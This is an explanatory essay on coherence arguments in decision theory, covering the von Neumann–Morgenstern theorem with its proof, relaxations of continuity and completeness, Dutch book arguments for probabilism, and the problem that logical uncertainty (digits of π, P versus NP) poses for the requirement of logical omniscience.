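# Coherence arguments and logical uncertainty: must a rational agent obey the Bayesian and von Neumann–Morgenstern theorems?

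## What a coherence argument is and what logical uncertainty is

Coherence arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. A coherence argument starts from a mathematical result about agents whose beliefs or preferences clash, typically that such an agent will accept a loss it could have avoided. It concludes that a rational agent's beliefs and preferences do not clash. In the best-known version, a rational agent has degrees of belief that follow the rules of probability and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have used such arguments for about a century.

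Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic or mathematics already settles as true or false, such as a claim about a distant digit of π. Everyone has some, but an agent that fully obeyed the probability axioms would have none, which creates a problem for coherence arguments.

### One decision and its vocabulary

Suppose a traveller has to catch a train and can get to the station by bus for $3 or by taxi for $20. The taxi always arrives in time, but the bus arrives too late if the roads are jammed. The possible outcomes, meaning the results the traveller cares about, are catching the train for $3, catching it for $20, and missing it after paying $3. The traveller ranks them in that order, from best to worst, and this ranking is a set of preferences. Some economists treat a preference as just a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's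 *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take it to be a judgement that one thing is more desirable than another, which explains the choice.

A possible world is a complete way things could be, with every question settled, from the traffic to the weather on Mars. For this decision the worlds fall into two groups, those with clear roads and those with jammed ones. The traveller does not know which group contains the actual world, but has a credence in each, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Say 0.8 for clear and 0.2 for jammed. Taking the bus then amounts to a lottery, a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each: 0.8 for the cheap trip and 0.2 for the missed train. (In this case the probabilities are the traveller's own credences. With a roulette wheel they would come from outside, and the theorems of decision theory differ in which of the two they assume.)

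A bare ranking does not settle what to do. The taxi lies somewhere between the cheap trip and the missed train, and the choice depends on how far up it lies. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed to measure this with another lottery. Give the missed train a utility of 0 and the cheap trip a utility of 1. Then look for the lottery between those two that the traveller finds exactly as good as the taxi. If it is the one with a 3/4 chance of the cheap trip, the taxi has a utility of 3/4. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so for the bus it is

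0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

This is greater than 0.75, so a traveller who maximises expected utility takes the bus. The traveller would call a taxi if their credence in clear roads were only 0.7.

The choice of 0 and 1 as end points was arbitrary. If every utility is multiplied by 4 and increased by 1, the three outcomes have utilities of 1, 4 and 5. The bus then scores 4.2 and the taxi 4, so the decision is the same. Utility scales, like temperature scales, depend on a choice of zero and unit. Because that choice is arbitrary for each traveller, comparing two travellers' utilities does not reveal which of them minds missing the train more.

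### Representation theorems and dominance theorems

Nothing so far shows that the traveller ought to decide this way. Two kinds of theorem are relevant to that question, and people often conflate them.

A representation theorem is a proof that numbers can describe any preferences that meet certain axioms. The simplest one concerns a finite set of options with no chance involved. It has two axioms. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. They are transitive if, whenever the agent finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, it also finds C at least as good as A. Given a finite set, there is a function *u* such that

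*u*(A) ≤ *u*(B) exactly when the agent finds B at least as good as A

if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. The proof amounts to lining the options up from worst to best and numbering them, with ties sharing a number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a stronger result for lotteries. Their conditions, the VNM axioms, are completeness, transitivity and two more called continuity and independence, and an agent whose preferences satisfy all four (coherent preferences, for short) chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The "as if" matters. It does not follow from a representation theorem that the agent calculates anything, or that an agent without a utility function comes to any harm.

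An option is dominated if it is worse than some available alternative in every possibility under consideration. A dominance theorem proves that an agent which breaks some axiom will, given the right sequence of offers, end up with a dominated result. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on why one might expect probabilities and utilities in good decision-makers, including advanced AI, gives a simple example. Someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. About to receive a mushroom slice, this person pays a penny to have pineapple instead, then accepts a free swap to onion, then a free swap to mushroom. They end up with the original slice and one penny less. Decision theorists call such a sequence of trades a money pump.

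The counterpart for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable by an agent's credences but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose the traveller has a credence of 0.8 that the roads are clear and 0.3 that they are jammed. By those credences, 80 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the roads are clear, and 30 cents is a fair price for one that pays a dollar if they are jammed. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and always return exactly $1. Under the probability axioms, a statement that is certain to be true has credence 1, no credence is below 0, and the credence that either of two incompatible statements is true equals the sum of the credences in each. The roads must be either clear or jammed, so the traveller's two credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. Credences that obey these axioms are called probabilistically coherent.

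People understandably merge the two kinds of theorem, because a single example can illustrate both. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. She has three fewer apples than if she had made no trades, which is a matter of dominance. Her trades also fit no exchange rate, since the first makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and the second only if it is worth at most 2. This lack of a consistent set of values is a failure of representation.

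A representation theorem requires all of its axioms together, but the pizza story supports only transitivity. Suppose someone cannot say whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, and does not consider the two outcomes equally good either. Their preferences violate completeness, so no utility function represents them, but the pizza story does not show that they will lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers think rationality does not require completeness. Anyone who defends the VNM axioms by pointing to losses must show, for each axiom, that violating it leads to a loss.

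### From a theorem to a norm

Coherence arguments vary a good deal in their details, but most of them have this form:

1. A theorem: an agent that breaks a certain axiom will, in some situation, accept bets or trades that leave it with a dominated result.
2. A premise: being open to such a result shows that the agent's credences or preferences are irrational.
3. A norm: every rational agent satisfies the axiom.

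The theorem is a mathematical result, and disputes about it are mostly about what the proof assumes. The standard money pump, for instance, assumes that an agent that finds X at least as desirable as Y is willing to trade Y for X whenever someone offers.

The premise is a philosophical claim. Defenders usually mean that the possible loss reveals an existing fault in the agent's preferences, not that the agent will lose money, since few people with circular tastes in pizza will ever meet a trader who exploits them. The agent took a series of steps, each acceptable by its own preferences, and ended up worse off by those same preferences. This criticism does not depend on which topping anybody ought to like. There are six ways to rank three toppings without ties, and a person who sticks to any one of them will never pay for a series of trades that leads back to the topping they started with.

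One can also argue for expected utility from a representation theorem. Since the theorem involves no loss, anyone who argues this way must claim that the axioms are themselves plausible requirements of rationality, and use the theorem only to derive expected utility from them.

The word "every" makes the norm ambitious. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* itself includes the caveat that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems, because there are too many possibilities to consider. If so, either no actual agent is rational or the norm describes an ideal. If it describes an ideal, its defenders need to explain how that ideal applies to agents that cannot reach it.

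The founding works span less than thirty years. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched a way to measure utility and the betting argument for probability in a 1926 essay. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed the betting argument in 1937. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their axioms in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944 and added the proof in the second edition of 1947. The American statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from preferences alone in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Money pumps appeared in the literature at about the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson and colleagues as an early example.

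### Uncertainty about what is already settled

The traveller's uncertainty about the roads is the ordinary kind. The roads are clear in some possible worlds and jammed in others, and the traveller has to look to find out which kind of world this is.

Suppose someone now asks the traveller whether the quadrillionth decimal digit of π is a 7. Nobody has computed that digit. The longest calculation of π that Yee lists in *y-cruncher*, the website of the program used for recent records, reached 314 trillion decimal digits in November 2025 after 110 days on a single server, which is less than a third of the way. (Volunteers have computed the quadrillionth *binary* digit, using a formula that skips the earlier digits, but this leaves the decimal digit unknown.) A sensible person would answer that the chance of a 7 is about one in ten.

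Yet the digit is the same in every possible world, because the definition of π determines it. An agent that divides its credence among possible worlds must therefore give 1 to the correct digit and 0 to the other nine, even if it has done no arithmetic. The general condition is called logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and aware of every logical consequence of one's beliefs. No agent with limited computing power meets it. The modest answer of one in ten breaks the probability axioms. Savage later raised a remote digit of π as a difficulty for his own theory.

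With π, people at least know a method that would produce the answer given enough time and storage. The P versus NP problem is harder. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list of 300 names is quick, since there are only 44,850 pairs to look up, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the candidates. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether the two classes are the same was still an open question on 3 December 2026,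 according to that day's edition of *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI.

Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, although no one has proved it. Fortnow's reason is that if the classes were equal, some algorithm could find a needle in a mostly unstructured haystack, which "just doesn't seem possible to me", though he adds that this is not a proof. New results can also count as evidence. In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-found proof that VP and VNP, two related classes of algebraic problems, are different. Many in the field had regarded that result as a step towards resolving P versus NP, but it is unclear how much it helps, and Quanta Magazine leaves the question open. People have to weigh such news as evidence, much as they would a weather report, whereas a logically omniscient agent would have no use for it because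 it would already know every logical consequence of its beliefs.

Older texts on logical uncertainty often use the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, as their example. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, and separate checks that Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* finished without errors. The hypothesis is now useful only as an example of past uncertainty. It was true before it was proved, so a mathematician who had given it a probability of 0.95 a month earlier was already violating the probability axioms,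 and could have satisfied them only by being certain of something that nobody had yet proved.

A coherence argument applies to such people without adjustment. Someone who gives each possible value of a digit of π a credence of one tenth will sell, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar on the correct digit, and so will lose ninety cents in every possible world. This loss is as certain as the one on the traffic tickets. But the buyer could pick the right ticket only by knowing the digit or being lucky, and the seller had no feasible way of working it out. Does the theorem still support a norm for every rational agent if those agents cannot know all of logic?

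## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the exact conditions under which an agent's ranking of lotteries amounts to maximising expected utility.

The theorem concerns lotteries over a finite list of outcomes. A lottery *p* gives each outcome *o* a probability *p*(*o*). An outcome that is sure to happen also counts as a lottery, one that gives that outcome probability 1. We write *p* ≿ *q* if the agent finds *p* at least as good as *q*. The agent is indifferent (*p* ∼ *q*) if both *p* ≿ *q* and *q* ≿ *p*, and it strictly prefers *p* (*p* ≻ *q*) if *p* ≿ *q* but not *q* ≿ *p*.

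Any two lotteries *p* and *q* can be mixed. For any number α between 0 and 1, the mixture α*p* + (1 − α)*q* gives each outcome *o* the probability α*p*(*o*) + (1 − α)*q*(*o*). We can picture the agent flipping a coin that lands heads with probability α, then playing *p* on heads and *q* on tails.

### The axioms and the theorem

The VNM axioms are these:

- Completeness: for all *p* and *q*, *p* ≿ *q* or *q* ≿ *p*. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
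- Transitivity: if *p* ≿ *q* and *q* ≿ *r*, then *p* ≿ *r*. The comparisons fit together into a single order.
- Continuity: if *p* ≿ *q* ≿ *r*, then αp + (1 − α)*r* ∼ *q* for some α from 0 to 1. Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as a lottery that lies between them.
- Independence: for all *p*, *q* and *r*, and every α above 0 and up to 1, *p* ≿ *q* if and only if α*p* + (1 − α)*r* ≿ α*q* + (1 − α)*r*. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.

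Textbooks word the axioms slightly differently, especially continuity. The versions above are close to those in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), a study of how to specify goals for AI systems.

Independence would be a poor rule for things that people consume together. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) remark in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that few people's preferences satisfy it among drinks with different proportions of coffee, milk and sugar. Lotteries are different because their outcomes are mutually exclusive. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing from *r*, so it is hard to see why *r* should affect the choice between *p* and *q*. Many people nevertheless violate the axiom in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s.

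The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, giving each outcome a real number, such that for all lotteries *p* and *q*

*p* ≿ *q* exactly when Σ *p*(*o*)*u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *q*(*o*)*u*(*o*),

where each sum runs over all the outcomes. The two sums are the expected utilities of *p* and *q*. Moreover, another function *v* represents the same preferences in this way if and only if *v*(*o*) = *k*·*u*(*o*) + *c* for some positive number *k* and some number *c*.

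### Why it is true

The proof is short and shows what each axiom contributes. This version follows Levin's lecture notes for economists, *Choice under Uncertainty* (2006).

1. Fix the ends of the scale. Since the list of outcomes is finite and preferences are complete and transitive, there is a best outcome *b* and a worst outcome *w*. If the agent is indifferent between them, it is indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant function will serve as *u*. Otherwise, let *L*(*t*) be the lottery that gives *b* with probability *t* and *w* with probability 1 − *t*. Independence implies that a higher *t* is always better. If *s* is greater than *t*, then *L*(*s*) and *L*(*t*) differ only in a share *s* − *t* of the probability, which goes to *b* in *L*(*s*) and to *w* in *L*(*t*).
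2. Measure each outcome. Every outcome *o* lies somewhere between *b* and *w*, so by continuity there is a number *u*(*o*) for which *o* ∼ *L*(*u*(*o*)). There is only one such number, because raising or lowering the chance of *b* would make the lottery better or worse than *o*.
3. Substitute. Take any lottery *p* and replace each outcome *o* in it with *L*(*u*(*o*)). By independence, the agent is indifferent to each replacement. The result is a two-stage lottery that can end only in *b* or *w*, and the total chance of *b* is Σ *p*(*o*)*u*(*o*).
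4. Compare. Every lottery is now exactly as good as some chance of *b*, and a greater chance of *b* is better. By transitivity the agent ranks the original lotteries in the order of these chances, which are their expected utilities.

The converse, that a ranking by expected utility satisfies the axioms, is easier to prove. The ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of the real numbers is. Mixing the same proportion of *r* into two lotteries shrinks the gap between their expected utilities but cannot reverse it. As α goes from 0 to 1, the expected utility of a mixture takes every value between those of the two lotteries being mixed, which gives continuity.

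To prove uniqueness, suppose *v* represents the same preferences. Then *o* ∼ *L*(*u*(*o*)) implies *v*(*o*) = *u*(*o*)*v*(*b*) + (1 − *u*(*o*))*v*(*w*). This is *u*(*o*) multiplied by the positive number *v*(*b*) − *v*(*w*), plus the constant *v*(*w*).

Nobody disputes the mathematics. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents the existence and uniqueness proofs in Lean, so a computer has checked them. The disagreements are about the axioms and the set-up that comes before them.

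### A raffle with three outcomes

Suppose a raffle can end with an entrant winning a bicycle (A), a tent (B) or nothing (C). The entrant likes the bicycle best and winning nothing least, so we can assign these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. The entrant finds the tent exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of the bicycle and a 0.3 chance of winning nothing, so the tent has a utility of 0.7.

The entrant can now choose between two tickets. The tent ticket gives a 0.5 chance of the tent and otherwise nothing. The bicycle ticket gives a 0.4 chance of the bicycle and otherwise nothing. The entrant considers the tent equivalent to a 0.7 chance of the bicycle, so by independence the tent ticket is equivalent to a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of the bicycle. The bicycle ticket gives a 0.4 chance, so an entrant who satisfies the axioms must prefer it.

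We can work out which of the two tickets the entrant prefers without asking. With three outcomes, the ranking of the outcomes and one number (here 0.7) determine the preference between every pair of lotteries. With *n* outcomes, the ranking and *n* − 2 such numbers are enough.

Levin illustrates this by drawing the lotteries over three outcomes as points of a triangle, with one outcome at each corner. When preferences satisfy the axioms, the lotteries that an agent finds equally good lie on a straight line, and all such lines are parallel. In the raffle, the line through the tent corner meets the opposite side seven tenths of the way from "nothing" to "bicycle". The tent ticket is halfway between the "nothing" corner and the tent corner, so the parallel line through it meets that side half as far along, at 0.35.

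A utility function contains more than the order of the outcomes. Taking the square root of each utility keeps the order, since the bicycle still has 1, the tent about 0.84 and nothing 0. But the tent ticket would then score about 0.42 and the bicycle ticket 0.40, which reverses the preference. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never reverses a preference. These changes also preserve the ratios between differences in utility, so the step from nothing to the tent is 7/3 as large as the step from the tent to the bicycle on every permitted scale. Saying that one outcome has twice the utility of another is meaningless, because that depends on where the zero is.

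### What the theorem takes as given

The theorem takes probabilities as given. MIT OpenCourseWare's 2015 lecture notes *Decision Making under Risk* observe that this is plausible in relatively few situations, such as casino games. In the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma points out that the theorem is compatible with any view of what probabilities are, including the view that they are an agent's own credences, provided that precise probabilities are already available. An agent whose credences add up to 1.1 therefore has no lotteries to rank, and the theorem gives it no reason to bring them down to 1.

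The list of outcomes is also given, and whether an agent's preferences violate the axioms can depend on how finely the list divides outcomes. A common rule is that an outcome's description should include everything that would affect the agent's preferences. But applied without limits, this rule can make the axioms empty. Suppose someone strictly prefers *b* to *a*, *c* to *b*, and *a* to *c*, which violates transitivity. If "*a* when the alternative is *b*" and "*a* when the alternative is *c*" count as different outcomes, the preferences are no longer circular. Thoma describes several proposals for preventing this. One, from the philosopher John Broome, is to treat two outcomes as different only if it would not be irrational to prefer one to the other. That restriction seems reasonable, but applying the axioms then requires a prior judgement about which preferences are rational.

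The simple version of the theorem also requires the list to be finite. For infinitely many outcomes, Levin mentions an extra axiom: if every outcome a lottery might produce is better than *q*, then the lottery itself is better than *q*.

The agent must also have preferences over every lottery that one can build from the outcomes, even those nobody will ever offer. Even in the raffle, this means infinitely many tickets. Some of the required comparisons are between options that nobody could choose between. Thoma gives an example from Broome, in which one option is an orange and the other is an apple when the alternative is a banana. In a choice between these two, the alternative to the apple would be the orange, not the banana.

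Finally, two descriptions of the same lottery count as one object. A coin toss for a ticket with a 0.7 chance of the bicycle is the same lottery as a 0.35 chance of the bicycle, so the agent cannot prefer one to the other. This is part of the definition of a lottery as an assignment of probabilities to outcomes, and is not stated in any of the four axioms. The MIT notes state that the definition assumes an agent who can work out the probabilities in a compound lottery. The third step of the proof relies on this when it adds up the chances of *b*. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.7 is easy, but the assumption also applies when the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. An agent that is uncertain about mathematics may fail to recognise that two lotteries are identical.

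### Utility as a description

In the proof, the tent's utility is 0.7 because the entrant is already indifferent between the tent and a 0.7 chance of the bicycle. Even if the entrant chose by habit or looked up each answer in a table, *u* would describe the choices as long as they reflected preferences that satisfy the axioms.

Many decision theorists hold that this is all there is to utility, a view Thoma calls constructivism. If they are right, the bicycle ticket's higher expected utility cannot explain why the entrant prefers it, because expected utility only summarises the entrant's preferences. The advice to maximise expected utility then amounts to advice to have preferences that satisfy the axioms. Someone whose preferences satisfy them already maximises expected utility by acting on those preferences, and someone whose preferences violate them has no utility function to maximise.

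Realists think that utility is a real psychological quantity, such as the strength of a desire. They can say that an agent has utilities even if its preferences violate the axioms, and that it ought to maximise their expected value. But they need an argument beyond the theorem, which shows only that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms *can* be described as maximising expected utility. Other descriptions fit the same preferences. For instance, ranking lotteries by the cube of their expected utility gives the same order. To treat *u* as the strength of an agent's desires, a realist has to explain why the expected-utility description, rather than another, reveals that strength.

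### Dropping continuity

The usual objection to continuity involves an outcome that seems incomparably bad. In Levin's example, the outcomes are gaining $10, gaining nothing, and being killed. Continuity implies that some gamble between being killed and gaining $10 is exactly as good as gaining nothing. Many people say they would never accept a gamble like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the tiny risk of being killed by a car. This is good evidence of what most people prefer, but weaker evidence that someone who consistently refused such risks would be irrational.

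Much of expected utility theory still holds without the continuity axiom. As Shakerinava and colleagues recount, Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if they can be represented by expected utilities that are lists of numbers, compared lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words. The first number decides, the second matters only if the first numbers are equal, and so on. Being killed might have the utility (−1, 0), gaining nothing (0, 0), and gaining $10 (0, 10). A gamble with a chance δ of death and otherwise $10 then has an expected utility of (−δ, 10(1 − δ)). This is worse than (0, 0) for every δ above zero and better when δ is zero, so the agent is never indifferent between the gamble and gaining nothing.

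As with ordinary utilities, one can multiply the number at any position in the lists by a positive factor and shift it by a constant without changing the ranking. Here one can also add any multiple of the numbers before it, as long as one makes the same change in every list.

Shakerinava and colleagues are interested in such preferences as a way to put safety first. In one of their examples, an agent moving across a small map gives up a high reward when another route is safer, but goes for the reward when both routes are equally safe. But almost every real option carries some risk of disaster, and an agent with lexicographic preferences would give up any amount of the lower-priority good for the slightest reduction in that risk. The second number would matter only when the risks were exactly equal, which is rare.

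Utility can also remain a single quantity if we enlarge the number system. In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) use numbers that include infinitesimals, such as a positive ε smaller than every positive real number. With a utility of −1 for death, 0 for nothing and 10ε for the money, the gamble scores −δ + 10(1 − δ)ε, which is negative for every positive real δ. They prove that every complete system of preferences that meets a condition modelled on de Finetti's ban on sure losses has a utility representation in some number system of this kind. Continuity therefore adds to the other axioms only that utilities are real numbers, and someone who gives it up can still think in terms of expected utility.

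### Dropping completeness

Completeness had doubters from the beginning. McCarthy and colleagues quote von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves, who found it "very dubious" that the axiom was an appropriate idealisation. Robert Aumann called it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". His *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without the axiom and showed that one could develop a parallel theory in which some pairs of options are not comparable.

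How serious the problem is depends partly on what a preference is. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness holds almost automatically, since an agent that has to choose will choose something. If it is a judgement about which option is better, the agent may not have made one. Thoma cites Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must either care for his sick mother or join the French Resistance. He may think about it for a long time without judging either option better or both equally good.

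The natural replacement for a single utility function is a set of them. The agent finds *p* at least as good as *q* exactly when *p* has at least as high an expected utility according to *every* function in the set. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, prove that preferences over lotteries have such a representation if they satisfy the other standard axioms. Their result covers any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones. (The form of continuity matters here, because the version stated above already asserts that certain lotteries are exactly as good as each other.)

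Suppose the raffle entrant cannot put an exact value on the tent. They find it at least as good as a 0.6 chance of the bicycle and no better than a 0.8 chance, and have no view about anything in between. The set then contains every function that gives the bicycle 1, nothing 0, and the tent some number from 0.6 to 0.8. The tent ticket is worth between 0.30 and 0.40, depending on the function. The bicycle ticket is worth 0.40 on all of them, so the entrant still prefers it. But if it offered only a 0.35 chance of the bicycle, it would be worth more than the tent ticket on some functions and less on others, and the entrant would have no preference. They would not be indifferent, because raising the chance to 0.36 would improve the bicycle ticket without making them prefer it to the tent ticket.

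According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in suggesting a weaker requirement, that preferences be coherently extendible. An agent may leave gaps in its preferences, but it must be possible to fill them without breaking the other axioms. The entrant meets this requirement, since any value for the tent strictly between 0.6 and 0.8 would fill the gap. However, an agent with such gaps is no longer described by a single utility function, up to scale and zero point.

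Someone who accepts incomplete preferences cannot always keep continuity, though some people treat it as a harmless technicality. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) shows that two plausible continuity conditions together imply completeness when preferences are transitive, satisfy independence and include at least one strict preference. Under the first condition, if *p* is better than *q*, then *p* stays better after one mixes in a small enough chance of anything else. Under the second, if *r* is worse than every mixture of *p* and *q* that contains some *p*, then *q* itself is at least as good as *r*. The entrant with the uncertain tent violates the first condition. They prefer the 0.40 bicycle ticket to the tent ticket, but mixing in any chance of nothing, however small, takes the bicycle ticket below 0.40, and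 the function that values the tent at 0.8 then ranks the tent ticket higher.

Even without continuity and completeness, transitivity and independence guarantee that preferences can be represented by a set of lexicographic utilities. McCarthy and colleagues think this supports the view that independence is the essence of expected utility theory. If so, a defence of the theory must above all explain what is wrong with violating independence. The representation theorem cannot do this, because independence is one of its assumptions.

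## Why beliefs should obey the probability axioms

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not apply to an agent whose credences are not probabilities, so the reasons for having probabilistically coherent credences must come from other arguments. The oldest relies on bets, and others rely on accuracy or on what any sensible scale of plausibility would look like. All of these concern an agent's credences at a single moment, so a separate argument is needed for how credences should change when the agent learns something.

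With *c*(A) for an agent's credence in a statement A, the probability axioms can be written as follows:

- Non-negativity: *c*(A) ≥ 0.
- Normalization: *c*(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth.
- Additivity: *c*(A or B) = *c*(A) + *c*(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

Probabilism is the view that a rational agent's credences satisfy all three axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) notes that, besides being logically omniscient, such an agent is never more confident of "A and B" than of A, and has equal credences in logically equivalent statements. Someone who thinks a die is more likely to land on six than on an even number violates the axioms, because six is an even number.

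### The Dutch book argument

The betting argument of Ramsey and de Finetti has four premises:

1. Prices: an agent with credence *p* in A considers *p* dollars a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, and is willing to buy or sell at that price.
2. Packages: if the agent considers each of several bets fair, it considers them fair together.
3. The theorem: if the agent's credences violate an axiom, some set of bets at those prices loses it money in every possible world.
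4. The fault: credences that make such a set of bets acceptable are irrational.

The traveller's tickets on clear and jammed roads were a Dutch book of this kind. Suppose someone else has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and get back $1, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, they would sell the two tickets to a bookmaker for 80 cents and then owe $1, again losing 20 cents.

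The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows, for each axiom, how an agent that violates it can be led into bets that guarantee a loss. The bets use tickets that pay a dollar if a given claim is true. An agent with a negative credence in A will pay someone to take a ticket on A. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in a logical truth will sell a ticket on it for 90 cents and then have to pay out a dollar. For additivity, suppose an agent gives 0.2 to a die landing on one, 0.2 to its landing on two, and 0.3 to "one or two". A bookmaker sells the agent the first two tickets for a total of 40 cents and buys the third from it for 30 cents. The agent must pay out on the third ticket whatever it wins on the first two, so it loses 10 cents however the die lands.

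### From credences to prices

Bets are an imperfect guide to belief. Most people dislike risking large sums, and Ramsey observed that they may also have a "reluctance to bother with trifles", so at best only a middle range of stakes reveals their credences. The seller of a bet receives money now and the buyer must wait for it, so the same person may value the two sides differently. Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, knows of no satisfactory statement of the Dutch Book argument. One difficulty is that placing a bet can change whether the proposition being bet on is true. A person who never gambles may be almost certain that they will make no bets this year, but if they bet on it, they will lose because the bet itself makes the proposition false.

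Defenders can avoid some of these problems by letting the bets pay out in utility instead of money. That does not help with an objection that the philosopher Brian Hedden raised in 2013. Let the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 work out the expected value of buying the rain ticket for 60 cents. They gain 40 cents if it rains and lose 60 cents if it does not, so the expected value is

0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12 cents.

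This is a bad bet by the person's own credences. The expected value is zero at a price of 50 cents, and at that price the two tickets cost $1 and return $1, so there is no Dutch book even though the credences violate the axioms. The premise about prices therefore assumes that the credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1, which is a substantial part of the conclusion.

One reply is that the person could equally have treated the 60 cents as a certain cost and compared it with an expected payout of 0.6 × $1, which makes the ticket look fair. Whether they accept the ticket therefore depends on how they calculate its value. Ramsey thought this was what is wrong with breaking the laws of probability, since the agent's choice would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". I think this reply succeeds for the rain case, but it means that the fault is the agent's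 conflicting evaluations, and the loss only illustrates it.

Prices and credences come apart in another way when the statement belongs to logic or mathematics. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 in an unproved mathematical statement. It must post a price for a ticket on it, and an opponent who knows the answer will then decide whether to buy or sell. If the agent posts 70 cents, it loses 30 cents if the statement is true and 70 cents if it is false, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42 cents. If it posts $1, it loses nothing if the statement is true and $1 if it is false, and its expected loss is only 30 cents. It should therefore post $1, even though 0.7 may be the credence that best fits its evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes cases of this kind to show that rational credences and rational betting prices can differ. (An opponent who knew tomorrow's weather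 could exploit a forecaster in the same way, but nobody would call that a Dutch book.)

The premise about packages also has counterexamples. In one from the encyclopedia, a person has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. They might accept either of two $2 bets for a chance of winning the price of a newspaper, but not both, because losing both would leave them without the bus fare. One can again state the bets in utilities, but only by assuming that the utilities of separate bets add up. In another counterexample, someone who already holds the 60-cent rain ticket may well refuse to pay more than 40 cents for the other ticket, because they can see that the pair will return exactly $1.

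However, only violations of additivity require a package of bets to guarantee a loss. A credence below 1 in a logical truth guarantees a loss on a single bet, so rejecting packages does not relax the demand for logical omniscience.

### De Finetti's theorem and its converse

De Finetti described geometrically which credences are open to a Dutch book. Given a finite list of statements, each possible world corresponds to a row of numbers, with 1 for each statement true in that world and 0 for each false one. For "rain" and "no rain" there are two rows, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The agent's credences form a row of the same length, in this case (0.6, 0.6). He proved that credences avoid a Dutch book over a set of worlds if and only if they are a weighted average of the rows for those worlds, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1.

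The weights are probabilities for the worlds, and the credence in a statement is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. When the set contains exactly the logically possible worlds, the weighted averages are therefore the probabilistically coherent credences. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove this for any finite list of statements, even if there are infinitely many worlds. (The choice of worlds is open to dispute, and Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, argues for a larger set.)

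In the rain case, the weighted averages form the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), where the two numbers add up to 1. The point (0.6, 0.6) is not on this line. If the statements are "rain", "wind" and "rain and wind", the four possible rows are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and the weighted averages fill the solid with these four corners.

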